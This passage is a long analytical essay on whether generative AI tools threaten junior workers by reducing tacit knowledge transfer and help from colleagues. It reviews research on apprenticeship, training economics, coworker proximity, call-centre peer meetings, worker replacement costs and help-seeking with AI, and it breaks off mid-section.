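# Does AI threaten junior workers' job security by eroding unwritten workplace knowledge and help from colleagues?

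## The claim and what its terms mean

Organisations rely partly on unwritten knowledge, which newcomers learn by working beside experienced colleagues, asking them questions, and making mistakes in front of them. Generative AI tools (software such as ChatGPT that writes text and code on request) have spread through offices since late 2022, and several economists and management scholars worry that they reduce this exchange. In their view, junior workers lose the most because they have the least of this knowledge and the fewest colleagues to turn to, and their jobs become less secure as a result.

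An invented example shows what they have in mind. A first-year analyst at an insurance company spends Monday mornings cleaning a spreadsheet of claims from forty branches. She deletes duplicates, fixes dates and looks for numbers that seem wrong. One week the Leeds branch shows no claims for the end of March. She asks the man at the next desk, who has worked there for eleven years. He tells her that Leeds closes its books early, so the missing claims will turn up in April, and that she should ring Priya in finance if they don't. While looking at her screen, he notices that she has left cancelled policies in an average. In ten minutes she has an answer, the name of someone who can help, and a correction she didn't know to ask for. He has also learned that she checks her work, which might help her when a promotion comes up.

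If she uses an AI tool, it removes the duplicates and repairs the dates in under a minute. It also flags the gap at Leeds and, when she asks about it, sensibly explains how analysts usually handle missing data. The file is ready by half past nine and is probably tidier than if she had done it herself. But the explanation will leave out the habits of the Leeds branch unless somebody wrote them down where the tool can search. She doesn't ask the neighbour about the gap. Her manager, seeing how little time the file now takes, may wonder whether the team needs two first-year analysts next autumn.

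The tool did the cleaning and also replaced the analyst's question to her neighbour. But a firm could automate the spreadsheet and still have the analyst talk to her neighbour every day.

### The argument in four premises

Put generally, the argument goes like this:

1. Much of what an organisation knows is tacit, and sits in people and in the ties between them.
2. AI tools reduce the occasions on which people pass this knowledge on and help one another.
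3. AI takes over junior tasks first, while experience and contacts protect senior staff.
4. Juniors who miss this learning are less secure in their jobs later.

Data cleaning is a fair example of a junior task that AI takes over early. Luis Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, describes a "supervision threshold" in *The AI Becker problem*, an essay in his newsletter, Silicon Continent. Below the threshold is work that AI can do with very little human oversight, such as writing data-cleaning scripts and standard employment contracts. Above it is work that needs judgement, such as noticing a subtle security hole in AI-written code. Soundararajan argues in *AI could mark the end of young people learning on the job* that losing early tasks makes workers less secure later, because experience protects against displacement and people who don't get the chance to build it never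 gain that protection.

Each premise in the chain needs its own evidence. If a manager drops an analyst's post because software now cleans the data, lost learning isn't needed to explain the decision. So even a steep fall in junior hiring cannot show by itself that fewer conversations between colleagues contributed to it. The claim about later insecurity will take the longest to test, because the first people to start work after ChatGPT appeared have been working for only about four years.

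### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Tacit knowledge is know-how gained by practice that its holder cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from skills like cycling. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and even if her theory of how she does it is wrong.

Polanyi explained this by distinguishing between attending to something and relying on it. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole (focal awareness) and relies on many small muscular movements (subsidiary awareness). She can't attend to those movements and rely on them at the same time. If she switches her full attention to them, she can no longer ride properly, much as a batsman who looks at the bat misses the ball. Knowledge is tacit to the extent that people cannot list the particulars they are relying on.

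Polanyi thought judgement works in the same way, and this is what matters for offices. People recognise a face without being able to say which features they go by. The British police of the time had a slide file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but they cannot use the list until they have practised applying it at the bedside under a teacher. The analyst's neighbour uses a more modest form of the same judgement in glancing at an average and seeing that something is off. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, gives a similar example from investment banking, where filling in a financial model is largely standard procedure, but choosing the right model and spotting the anomaly that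 the procedure misses take judgement.

Such a skill can be taught, but instruction always leaves a gap that the pupil has to close by her own effort. Polanyi's answer was apprenticeship, in which the pupil watches and imitates the master and picks up even rules that he doesn't know he follows. Polanyi concluded that an art is lost if it falls out of use for a generation.

LSE's *Tacit Knowledge*, a philosophical background paper, distinguishes a weak and a strong reading of Polanyi's claim and notes that he shifts between them. The weak reading is that people can use a rule nobody has spelled out, and the strong one is that nobody could ever spell it out. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that if a machine can reproduce a skilled performance, its program describes the skill, so the knowledge could be expressed after all. *Tacit Knowledge* replies that similar results can have different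 causes. For example, a mechanical watch and a quartz watch tell the same time, but taking one apart reveals little about the other. That reply seems right, and in practice it means that software that catches a bad average doesn't thereby give the analyst the ability to catch one.

A skill that is hard to describe can still be automated. Ide points out that current AI systems learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down first.

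Codified knowledge is written down in rules, manuals, textbooks or databases, so people can learn it without the author present. The fact about Leeds was merely unwritten. Nobody had recorded it, but the neighbour easily put it into one sentence, so it was neither codified nor tacit. It is part of institutional knowledge, which covers a particular organisation's history, systems and exceptions, and who knows or decides what there. Some institutional knowledge is tacit, some is codified, and much of it is merely unwritten. Popular versions of the argument tend to blur these distinctions, although the remedy depends on them. A shared document would fix the Leeds problem, but a first-year analyst can't learn to spot bad averages from a document.

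### General skill, firm-specific skill and contacts

Knowledge also differs in where it is useful, and here the standard account is Gary Becker's. General training, as Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, defined it, is useful at many firms besides the one that provides it. His examples are a machinist whom the army trained and a doctor who interned at one hospital and can work at others. In a competitive labour market rival employers will pay such a person her full worth, so the firm that trained her recovers nothing, and it will train her only if she bears the cost. She does so by accepting a lower wage while she learns:

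wage in training = what she could produce if she spent no time learning − full cost of her training

Suppose, using invented figures, that a trainee could produce £40,000 a year and her training costs £12,000, including the output she gives up. If that cost comes out of her pay, her wage is £28,000. If an AI tool does most of her tasks and her work is worth only £15,000, the same training leaves her a wage of £3,000. If her work were worth less than £12,000, she would have to pay the firm to employ her. Economic models of lost training start from this shrinking gap between the value of a trainee's work and the cost of training her.

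Firm-specific human capital, the other half of Becker's distinction, is skill and knowledge that raise a worker's output at her present employer but not elsewhere. Other employers won't pay her more for knowing how Leeds keeps its books. Her employer can therefore afford to pay for part of the learning, and it loses that investment if she leaves. Its interest in keeping her is the main economic reason to think that inside knowledge protects jobs. That protection lasts only as long as the firm needs a person to hold the knowledge.

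The two distinctions cut across each other, as examples from the insurance company show.

| | Useful at many employers | Useful at this employer |
|---|---|---|
| Codified | Accounting rules in a textbook | The written guide to the claims database |
| Unwritten, but easy to write down | A shortcut that most analysts know | Leeds closes its books early |
| Tacit | An eye for an average that looks wrong | A feel for which branch managers' figures to trust |

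*The Capability Transfer* (2026) explains why the right-hand column may be harder for an AI tool bought from outside the firm. Companies that sell AI can draw on public text for part of a trade's tacit work, but nobody publishes a record of one firm's clients, its old computer systems or its regulator's habits. A tool with access to the firm's own files and messages would narrow the gap, at least for what someone has typed.

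Contacts are the colleagues whom a worker can approach with a problem and who know her work. Peer support is the help, feedback and encouragement they give her, and their advocacy when someone is deciding on promotions. Without trust, people in many settings refuse to share what they know. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a talk summary from Markus' Academy, lists this among the reasons why AI cannot hold authority in a firm.

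An engineer with twenty-five years in the trade who joins a new firm has deep general skill, much of it tacit, but at first she knows little about the firm's systems. If general experience protects senior staff, she is safe, but if inside knowledge and contacts protect them, she is about as exposed as a new graduate.

A 24-year-old who has been at the same firm for three years counts as junior in a study that defines junior workers as those aged 22 to 25. Yet he may be the only person there who understands the billing system, and many of his colleagues may owe him favours.

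Another case is the remote hire who has met none of her colleagues. She can read every company manual and may be very good at her trade, but she has no one she would feel comfortable asking for help. An AI tool therefore doesn't replace help from a colleague, and it may well be the best help available to her. The worry is that she will get by on it and never get to know her colleagues.

Age, experience, tenure and contacts usually increase together, which is why people treat them as one thing. A finding that older workers fare better than younger ones in jobs that use AI doesn't show which of the four protected them.

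### Keeping a job, getting one and moving up

Job security, strictly speaking, is the chance of keeping one's job. Much of the public alarm is about the chance of getting a first job, and the part of the argument about missed learning is often about the chance of promotion. The same event can raise one of these chances and lower another.

A hypothetical firm has ten junior analysts. In an ordinary year, two leave for other employers, one is promoted, and the firm hires three replacements. If it hires nobody this year, it ends the year with seven juniors, a fall of 30 percent, without dismissing anyone. The two who left count as separations, a term that covers any end of a job, including resignation. The other seven still have their jobs, but three graduates the firm would once have hired are still looking for work. The remaining juniors may be promoted faster because they have fewer rivals,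 or more slowly if AI tools reduce the number of senior staff the firm needs.

Something like this may be happening, but the evidence so far fits the argument poorly. *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (Garicano, 2025) summarises research by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum in which junior employment at firms that adopt AI falls mainly through slower hiring, while promotions of existing juniors rise. These existing juniors are the ones whose conversations with colleagues an AI tool could displace, yet the people losing out are those who were never hired and had no colleagues there to learn from. A defender of the argument could reply that juniors are now being promoted for what they learned before the tools arrived, and that the harm will appear later. That could be true, but it is a forecast about future job insecurity.

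### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, came to the problem through surgery. His *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* follows one trainee surgeon. In open surgery, she and the senior surgeon both have their hands in the patient for most of a two-hour operation. With a surgical robot, the senior surgeon can do the whole procedure alone from a console, and she is lucky to get fifteen minutes of practice in four hours. His field research, *Shadow Learning* (2018), found that only a minority of trainees in robotic surgery became competent. He sees the same separation of novices from experts in banks and in law firms that automate document review. The surgical research is good evidence of how a machine can leave novices with little of the work, but it concerns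 robots that a surgeon steers, and the trainees kept their jobs even though they lost practice.

In Garicano's version, employers hold back from training junior workers because trainees no longer produce anything worth billing while they learn. He writes in Silicon Continent that a law firm could bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, and that this income paid for the associate's training. In Becker's account, employers held back from general training because a rival might poach the trainee.

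Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia for a decade, prominently stated this worry in September 2026. In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, Harker (2026) asks why firms ever hired juniors, given that partners had to check and often redo first-year associates' documents, and senior doctors often had to retake the patient histories that residents had taken. He answers that firms were paying to develop future senior colleagues, and the juniors' output only helped offset the cost. Once AI produces that output, he argues, firms invest less in juniors and the supply of future seniors shrinks.

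Harker calls the juniors' work unproductive, while Garicano says clients pay hundreds of dollars an hour for it. This disagreement matters less than it seems, because both arguments depend on the work having had some value. If it had none, AI could not have removed a subsidy by doing it, and the reason for hiring juniors would not have changed.

Harker also doubts that AI caused the hiring slump. Job postings in the occupations with the highest AI exposure (a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do or is used for) peaked in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Researchers at Stanford reply that the most exposed jobs are generally not the most sensitive to interest rates, and that the gap for young workers has kept widening as rates came down. Economists at the New York Fed, whom McKinsey cites, point to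 remote work, which makes novices harder to train. Their explanation would confirm that junior workers depend on learning from colleagues, but it would also mean that AI had little to do with the slump.

Other doubts concern the argument's premises. Garicano himself warned in a 2026 talk, as summarized by Markus' Academy, that a job can be full of tasks AI can do and still not disappear. In *The Expertise Upheaval*, Sigelman, Fuller and colleagues (2025) expect AI to shorten the time it takes to master some roles while removing entry-level positions in others. Garicano, Li and Wu argue that AI narrows the gap between novices and veterans. If so, experience protects senior staff less than the argument implies.

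*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) reports that an additional year of experience now raises pay more early in a career, and less late in one, than it used to. The smaller late-career gains fit poorly with the idea that long experience protects workers from AI. The larger early-career gains suggest that the first years of practice are now worth more, so a junior who misses them would have more to lose.

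## How organisations hold unwritten knowledge, pass it on and lose it

If the analyst's neighbour at the insurance company retires in June, the company loses his ability to spot a bad average. The Monday routine mostly survives. The branches still send their files, someone still cleans them, and finance still expects them by Tuesday, though nobody in the building could explain every step. Priya still works in finance and knows about Leeds, but next year's analyst has never heard of her, so he can't use what she knows until somebody gives him her name.

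Skill, routines and contacts all fit the premise that an organisation's knowledge lies in people and in the ties between them. But they are lost in different ways, and a firm that wants to keep them has to protect each one differently.

### Skill, routines and knowing whom to ask

A person's skill leaves when the person does, and others can learn it only if that person spends time with them. Ide points out that the expert's time therefore limits how much skill can be passed on. A senior partner can't teach a thousand trainees at once, whereas a firm can send them all the same manual.

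Routines belong to groups. The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) that firms retain their know-how largely by using it. Each worker knows her own part and recognises the signal to begin it, and the routine works even though no one person could describe all of it. A routine can survive one worker's departure because the people who remain show the replacement what they expect of her. Disruption is harder to recover from. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* reports that aircraft makers avoid changing a production process once it is running. Executives in the industry believe that even a change meant to raise efficiency can upset workers' habits and reduce productivity.

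Contacts matter because nobody knows everything the job requires. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in 1986, Kelley and Caplan tried to find out why some people at Bell Labs, then one of the world's most innovative research laboratories, did so much better than their colleagues. They found that the top performers had made an effort to build networks of colleagues with whom they traded ideas, help and expertise, whereas people had expected them to be cleverer. It is harder to say how much the networks contributed to their success, since people probably respond faster to a top performer than to a beginner.

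### How a newcomer learns

The best-known description of learning on the job is Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger's *Situated Learning* (1991), which compares apprentices in several very different trades, including tailors in Liberia, midwives in Mexico and butchers in American supermarkets. Lave and Wenger called this kind of learning "legitimate peripheral participation". The newcomer has a recognised place in the group and does small but real parts of its work, then takes on more as she becomes able to.

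An apprentice tailor starts by watching the masters cut and sew in their shop, so he knows what a good garment looks like, and how a working day goes, long before he can make anything himself.

Then he does small parts of the job. The tailors teach the steps of making a garment in reverse order. The apprentice begins with finishing, such as sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs, then learns to sew the pieces together, and only later learns to cut the cloth. By handling finished garments he sees how they fit together, and by sewing the pieces he learns why the cutter shaped them that way. His early mistakes are also easy to fix, because he can redo a crooked button in a minute, while a bad cut ruins the cloth. Similarly, the insurance analyst cleans the claims file, handling every branch's numbers for months before anyone asks her to draw a conclusion from them.

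After that somebody has to correct her, so a skilled person must be able to see her work. Lave and Wenger describe apprentice butchers who went without this correction. Supermarkets often put an apprentice on the meat-wrapping machine and, if he did the job well, left him there, in some cases for years. In some stores he couldn't see the experienced butchers cutting from where he stood. He was doing useful work in an entry-level job but learning very little butchery.

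The last ingredient is stories about things that went wrong. Julian Orr, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, followed the company's photocopier technicians on their rounds and described them in *Talking about Machines* (1996). Xerox gave the technicians manuals that led them step by step from an error code to a repair. But copiers broke down in ways that the manuals' writers had not foreseen, and then the technicians relied on talking to each other. In one case a machine kept reporting an error that didn't fit its behaviour. The technician and the specialist he had called in spent hours trading stories about other faulty machines until they could explain all the symptoms. Technicians told the same kind of story over lunch and coffee, so a newcomer who listened would hear about faults he had not yet met and the circumstances in which they occurred.

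The two books describe a few workplaces in detail and are convincing about how people learn, but neither compares apprentices who watched colleagues work and heard their stories with similar apprentices who did not. Economists have since come closer to making that comparison. Their evidence does not concern AI, but it measures what workers gain from one another and what firms lose when someone leaves.

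### Engineers who sit beside their teammates

In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023) studied software engineers at a large American online retailer. The engineers were on average 29 years old and had been there for 1.4 years. Colleagues had to review an engineer's code and comment in writing before it could go live, which left an unusually full record of people correcting one another, with 174,014 comments on 29,809 pieces of code between August 2019 and December 2020. Outside engineers hired to rate a sample judged about three-quarters of the comments helpful and half of them good at explaining the reasoning.

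Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart on the same campus, often only because there had been no free desk near the team when somebody joined. When the pandemic closed the offices in 2020, everyone worked from home. If sitting together had been producing extra feedback, the one-building teams' advantage should then have shrunk. While the offices were open, their engineers received 1.92 more comments per program than similar engineers on the two-building teams. With the offices closed, the gap fell to 0.57.

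effect of sitting together = 1.92 − 0.57 = 1.35 comments per program

When the researchers also allowed for fixed differences between individual engineers, the estimate rose slightly, to 1.47 comments, or 18.3 percent. Reviewers from other teams did not comment more on the one-building teams' code before the pandemic, so messier code is unlikely to explain the extra comments from teammates.

Even a short distance between teammates reduced feedback. Engineers on teams split by the ten-minute walk got no more of it than those whose teammates were in other states. One distant colleague was enough to move the daily meeting to video, and the people who still sat together then exchanged 14.5 percent less feedback with each other. About half of the overall effect came from back-and-forth about the code. Much of this was follow-up questions, and engineers near their teammates asked 48 percent more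 of them. The study counts only written comments, so it misses what people said in person.

The newest and youngest engineers lost the most feedback when their teams dispersed. So did women, partly because they asked fewer people for comments when they couldn't ask in person. Sitting near teammates made no detectable difference to the feedback received by engineers who were neither young nor new to the firm.

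Engineers could receive more comments without learning more, so the better evidence of learning comes from the months when everyone worked from home and received about the same amount of feedback. Engineers who had previously sat with their whole team were 2.4 percentage points less likely to add files that somebody deleted within six months, and 3.1 points less likely to introduce a bug serious enough for colleagues to reverse the change at once. The more months they had spent in a one-building team, the better their code was. Only about 3.5 percent of programs contained such a bug, so a difference of 3.1 points is almost implausibly large, and the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. But a similar pattern appeared when the retailer called people back to the office three days a week. Engineers whose teams were all in the same city then introduced fewer bugs than those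 with distant teammates, by 1.4 points overall and 2.7 points among recent hires.

Mentoring reduced senior engineers' own output. Before the pandemic, seniors who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the main code-base than seniors on teams split between two buildings. Engineers at the firm typically wrote about two a month. The difference disappeared when the offices closed. One senior engineer, hearing the results at an internal presentation, called them "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

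While the offices were closed, 1.2 percent of the engineers from one-building teams left each month for what they said was a better job, compared with 0.9 percent of similar engineers from the other teams. By the end of the closures, other firms had hired away almost a quarter of the one-building group and about a sixth of the rest. The researchers found no difference in firings or layoffs. Colleagues' help seems to have given engineers, especially young ones, better options elsewhere without making them visibly safer in their current jobs. That may be partly because programmers were in great demand for much of this period, so their employer had little reason to dismiss anyone. Its dismissals are therefore weak evidence of whom it would keep in a slump.

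The retailer paid the better-trained engineers no more than the others and, unsurprisingly, they left. Becker's account of general training predicts this kind of poaching, and the retailer had used some of its senior engineers' time to train them. Emanuel and colleagues suspect that people who sit together keep teaching one another anyway because they are friends.

### Why sales agents did not ask

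The retailer's rules required someone to look at a junior's code. Most offices have no such rule, so workers who want help have to ask for it. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment to find out what stops people from asking.

Researchers worked with an American call centre that sells television, phone and internet packages. The phone system assigns calls at random, so agents in the same division face the same mix of customers, yet some sell far more than others. An agent ranked a quarter of the way from the top brought in about 48 percent more revenue per call than one ranked a quarter of the way from the bottom. Long-serving agents sold more on average, but the spread was just as wide among agents with above-average tenure. Many had spent a long time in the job without learning what the best sellers knew.

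In the summer of 2017, the researchers gave each of 653 agents a randomly chosen partner for four weeks, though half of the agents changed partners every week. The researchers had also randomly assigned each sales manager to one of four groups, and the manager's group determined what the partners had to do.

| Group | What the partners did | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Twenty weeks later |
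|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Saw their joint results on a screen | No change | No change |
| Meetings | Filled in worksheets about difficult calls, asked each other for advice, and could meet again over a free lunch | Up 24% | Still 18–21% above control |
| Prizes | Competed with other pairs for prizes worth about $50 | Up 13% | No detectable gain |
| Meetings and prizes | Both | About the same as meetings alone | Still 18–21% above control |

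In the journal version of the paper, which lists the same four researchers in a different order, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues describe the gain from meetings more cautiously, as more than 15 percent. Either gain is large, given that the meetings involved little more than a worksheet and a seven-dollar sandwich.

The prizes made people try harder for a month, but the meetings evidently taught them something, because the gain lasted at least twenty weeks after the experiment ended. It was largest for weak sellers paired with strong ones. The strong sellers in those pairs sold as much as before, so teaching did not measurably reduce their output, as it did for the senior engineers. The difference may be that agents usually have some idle time between calls, whereas programmers have to stop writing their own code to review someone else's.

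Agents already knew who the best sellers were and believed that their advice would help, and the sellers were willing to give it without a prize. But agents had lacked a comfortable way to ask. One agent said that an "intimidation factor" had kept her from approaching colleagues, and that the meetings gave her an excuse to talk to one of the best sellers in the company. The sales team leaders had expected the prizes to work. After seeing the results, management built a version of the meetings into new agents' training.

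This is strong evidence because workers were randomly assigned to the meetings. But it comes from a young workforce with high turnover, in a job where each person works alone and a computer scores every call. It is unclear whether a worksheet would help a first-year lawyer as much.

### Can a firm simply replace the leaver?

People leave organisations all the time and most organisations carry on, so one could object that what the leavers knew can't have mattered very much. This objection is difficult to test, because people often leave when a firm is already in trouble and would do badly anyway.

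Jäger and Heining (2022), in *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, got round this by studying unexpected deaths. They used German social security records to find about 34,000 firms with fewer than thirty employees in which a worker had died, leaving out anyone who had been in hospital or off sick for long in the previous five years. They then compared these firms with similar ones where nobody had died.

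Jäger and Heining found that after a worker died, the surviving coworkers' earnings rose by about 0.6 percent in the following year, and they became more likely to stay with the firm. Over five years the extra pay came to nearly €3,300 per death, or about 13 percent of the average deceased worker's annual earnings. The effects were bigger when the person who died had been at the firm a long time or had a specialised occupation. If firms could immediately hire equally good replacements, a death would not change what they were willing to pay everyone else. Jäger and Heining conclude that the firms were paying to keep people they couldn't easily replace.

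Surveys that ask firms about recruitment and training usually put the cost of replacing a worker at about a month's pay. Jäger and Heining fitted an economic model to their results and got about two years' pay, or about one year's if some of the extra earnings were for longer hours. Their estimates depend a good deal on the model, but the rise in pay and retention does not, and it is enough to rule out the idea that workers are interchangeable.

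It doesn't prove that the dead worker's knowledge was the reason. Good machinists may be hard to find, and the effects were larger where few local workers had the occupation. But after the death of a manager or a highly skilled or specialised worker, colleagues in *other* occupations earned less, which suggests that the person's know-how had made them more productive. Nobody can check this, because the records contain no usable data on the firms' output. The results may also not apply to large firms, since a firm with two thousand employees probably has several people who understand the boiler, where a firm with twenty may have only one.

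A different line of research looks for the loss in production itself. Lockheed built 250 of its L-1011 airliners between 1970 and 1984. For the first 112 planes the company got steadily better at it, until a plane took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth of what the first one had needed. Then the hours began to climb again, although Lockheed had by now built more of these planes than ever. Benkard explained the reversal by supposing that a firm's experience wears away:

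experience this month = 0.96 × experience last month + planes built last month

He estimated the figure of 0.96 from Lockheed's records. Over twelve months it compounds to 0.61, so 39 percent of the experience on hand at the start of a year is gone by the end. In the same model, doubling the stock of experience cuts the labour needed to build a plane by 35 to 40 percent. On these estimates, after a year without building anything, the next plane would need roughly 40 percent more labour.

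Layoffs are part of Benkard's explanation. When orders fell, workers left, and when orders recovered, the company often couldn't get the same people back. The union contract made things worse by letting senior workers claim better jobs as they opened and take juniors' jobs during layoffs, so one vacancy could lead as many as ten people to change jobs. Much of the workforce was then learning new jobs, including many people who had never left the company. Benkard could not separate the effects of turnover and job changes from forgetting by individuals, some of whom went weeks without repeating a task.

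Other researchers have lowered the estimates of forgetting considerably. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple reported in 1990 that American shipyards lost knowledge quickly during the Second World War. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and found much less forgetting, possibly none. For aircraft, Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had been economists at Lockheed's competitor McDonnell Douglas. They found that parts shortages and strikes accounted for most of what looked like forgetting. During strikes, when supervisors stayed on and worked the line, costs rose a little and soon returned to normal, perhaps because managers had retained the knowledge.

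Their case against Benkard also has weaknesses. They had no figures for parts shortages at Lockheed and had to use a substitute, and Benkard had already tried and failed to explain the rising hours by a 1977 strike. Still, a loss of 39 percent a year now looks like an upper estimate. The factory studies are the least secure evidence that organisations lose what their people know.

### Tacit, or just never written down?

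A sceptic can accept all this and still object to the word "tacit", because perhaps most of what colleagues tell each other is merely unwritten, like the fact about Leeds.

The sceptic is largely right about the call centre. Between 72 and 82 percent of the agents' worksheets contained practical advice, such as what to say when pitching a bundle of products, how to handle a customer's credit check, and when to offer a discount. The rest offered encouragement such as "stay positive". The agents who had written down practical advice had the largest lasting gains. Advice that an agent can easily write on a form is not tacit in Polanyi's sense. Xerox similarly concluded that its technicians' stories could be written down, and in the 1990s it built Eureka, a database to which technicians submitted repair tips for their colleagues to check and use.

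The sceptic has more trouble explaining the engineers' results. Each review comment was explicit, and the system stored all of them. But the engineers who had received more comments later wrote better code in programs that those comments did not cover. That suggests they had picked up some general judgement from many small corrections, much as Polanyi's medical students did at the bedside. Nobody has shown that they would have learned as much by reading other people's old comments.

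Giving people a database also isn't enough to get them to write down what they know. The retailer's engineers could comment on one another's code as easily from home as from the office, but they did it less from home. Sandvik and colleagues found that valuable tips had gone unshared for years in a room full of people who could have asked for them. The man who knew about Leeds had no reason to record what he knew, because he didn't realise that anyone lacked it until the analyst asked. Ide also quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr as saying that a complete set of instructions for every technique would be too expensive to write.

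The premise is better supported if it doesn't require the knowledge to be tacit, in the sense of impossible to put into words. Colleagues hold a lot of useful knowledge that newcomers lack, and it spreads mainly when people work near each other or have a reason to talk. Nobody has measured how much of it is tacit.

An employer that finds it hard to train people can also hire those trained elsewhere, as the retailer seems to have done. More than half of the engineers it hired before its offices closed and after they reopened were under 29, compared with fewer than a third during the closures, when newcomers could not sit with colleagues. Older engineers may have been more willing to apply at that time. But if the retailer preferred them because it could no longer teach beginners, some young people missed out on jobs there, and the experienced recruits would still have had to ask somebody how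 the company's own systems worked.

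## Asking AI instead of a colleague

The call-centre agents who avoided the best sellers believed their advice was good but disliked having to ask for it. An AI tool spares workers that discomfort, but a worker who takes every problem to it may hardly speak to the colleagues who could have helped her. This is the second premise's point about peer support.

Most of the evidence comes from software developers, who adopted AI tools early, and most of it is self-reported. Another limitation is that researchers have mostly studied how people work with AI, and much less how people who use AI work with each other, according to a literature review cited in *At What Cost?* (2026), a paper on developers' well-being.

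### What it costs to ask

A colleague's answer may save hours of work, but asking takes up his time and leaves the asker owing him a favour. She also has to admit that she couldn't manage alone, and she may worry that this makes her look less competent. Management scholars call this the help-seeker's dilemma. A first-year analyst has the most to ask about, and she may also feel the most pressure to prove herself.

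People often hesitate to ask for help for fear of seeming incompetent, according to *Seeking Help May Enhance Perceptions of Competence* (2026), but its title suggests that asking may make them seem more competent. However, Geller and Bamberger, in *The impact of help seeking on individual task performance*, studied 110 newly hired customer-service staff and found no overall link between how much help they sought and how well they performed. Geller and Bamberger argue that the effect depends on why people ask. Someone who wants a colleague to solve the problem will presumably learn less than someone who wants to know how the colleague would solve it.

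An AI tool changes the calculation in two ways. It costs almost nothing to ask, since it answers at once, nobody else need know, and she owes it no favour. It also reduces what a colleague can add:

she asks her colleague if: what his answer would add to what she already has > the cost of asking him

Suppose, with invented figures, that the insurance analyst expects her neighbour's answer to save her thirty minutes, and that the time and embarrassment of asking him feel as bad as losing ten. Without an AI tool, she asks him. If an AI tool has already saved her twenty-five of those minutes, he can save her only five more, so she doesn't ask, even though his answer would have been better than the tool's.

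She also can't weigh benefits she doesn't expect, such as the contact and the correction that came with the answer about Leeds. She could make a sensible choice every time and still end up with less support than she would have wanted.

### An experiment with imaginary tasks

Chow and colleagues tested whether working with AI makes people less inclined to ask colleagues for help. They recruited 248 American office workers who already used AI at work at least a few times a week. Each read about ten situations set in an imaginary job, with a presentation due the same day. Participants imagined doing a task with an AI tool in eight of the situations and without AI in the other two (one for a few early participants). After each situation, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value a named colleague's feedback on the task, seek it, and use it. The average of the three ratings was their help-seeking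 score.

Across 2,444 ratings, willingness to ask the colleague was 0.24 points lower when AI had helped with the task (standard error 0.036), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The drop was modest. Average scores for the different tasks were between about 3.6 and 4, so people with AI were still fairly willing to ask. A separate score, for how comfortable they would be involving the colleague and whether they would rather work without him, fell by about the same amount.

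The fall depended on the task.

| Task | Fall in help-seeking score with AI |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming ideas | 0.41 |
| Getting feedback on a piece of work | 0.26 |
| Having one's view of a task confirmed | 0.17 (could be chance) |
| Looking up information | 0.12 (could be chance) |

People were already least keen to ask a colleague when they needed to look something up, and several said they didn't like to bother others with questions of fact. This may be why looking things up did not show the biggest fall, even though chatbots are so convenient for it. For brainstorming, some participants thought the tool would have better ideas than their coworkers. Another reason, Chow and colleagues suggest, is that it's hard to tell whether a list of ideas is good enough. They think polished output may be especially likely to mislead novices, though they did not test this.

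The fall in help-seeking depended heavily on who could see the conversation with the AI. In half of the AI scenarios the worker used the tool privately, and in the other half she used it in a shared workspace that her colleagues could read. Help-seeking scores were 0.31 points lower with private use. Since the average fall was 0.24, this implies a fall of roughly 0.39 points for private use and only about 0.09 for shared use. Participants explained that in a shared workspace they wouldn't have to describe the problem from scratch, and that colleagues could see they had already tried. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of shared workspaces, because in those scenarios the colleague could already see the problem and the worker had less to admit. Still, people in many organisations mostly use these tools privately.

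Two other features made no detectable difference to how willing participants were to ask. One was whether the AI had done the whole task or only assisted. The other was whether it could search the company's documents and messages or had only general knowledge. The second result is surprising if people go to colleagues mainly for inside information, because a tool that can search company files should then replace more of those requests.

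The experiment measured intentions, and people don't always do what they say they would. Each participant also rated scenarios of both kinds, so some may have guessed what the experiment was testing. More seriously for the argument about juniors, the scenarios described the colleagues as peers with similar tenure, so the experiment didn't test whether people would ask someone much more senior.

Chow and colleagues found that junior staff scored 0.50 points lower on help-seeking than managers in the AI scenarios. This is weak evidence that AI cuts juniors off more than others. The comparison was exploratory and included only 21 managers, and senior staff who were not managers scored almost as low as the juniors, 0.41 points below the managers. It also leaves out the scenarios without AI, so the juniors may have been just as reluctant to ask for help without the tool. How long people had worked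 for their employer made no difference.

### Which questions still go to people

Reports from real workplaces partly fit the experiment. In *Transforming Software Development with Generative AI*, Ulfsnes, Moe and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 people in software work and heard that they were already asking AI for help instead of co-workers.

For *From Disruptions to Discussions* (2026), published in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, Marie Salomon and colleagues followed 30 professional developers for 5 to 12 working days. They collected 834 short responses from the developers during and at the end of the day, and interviewed 22 of them. They then surveyed another 131 developers to see whether the findings held. Of those 131, 51 percent said they now ask AI for technical help they would once have asked a person for, according to *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk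 to each other?*, a newsletter article from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership.

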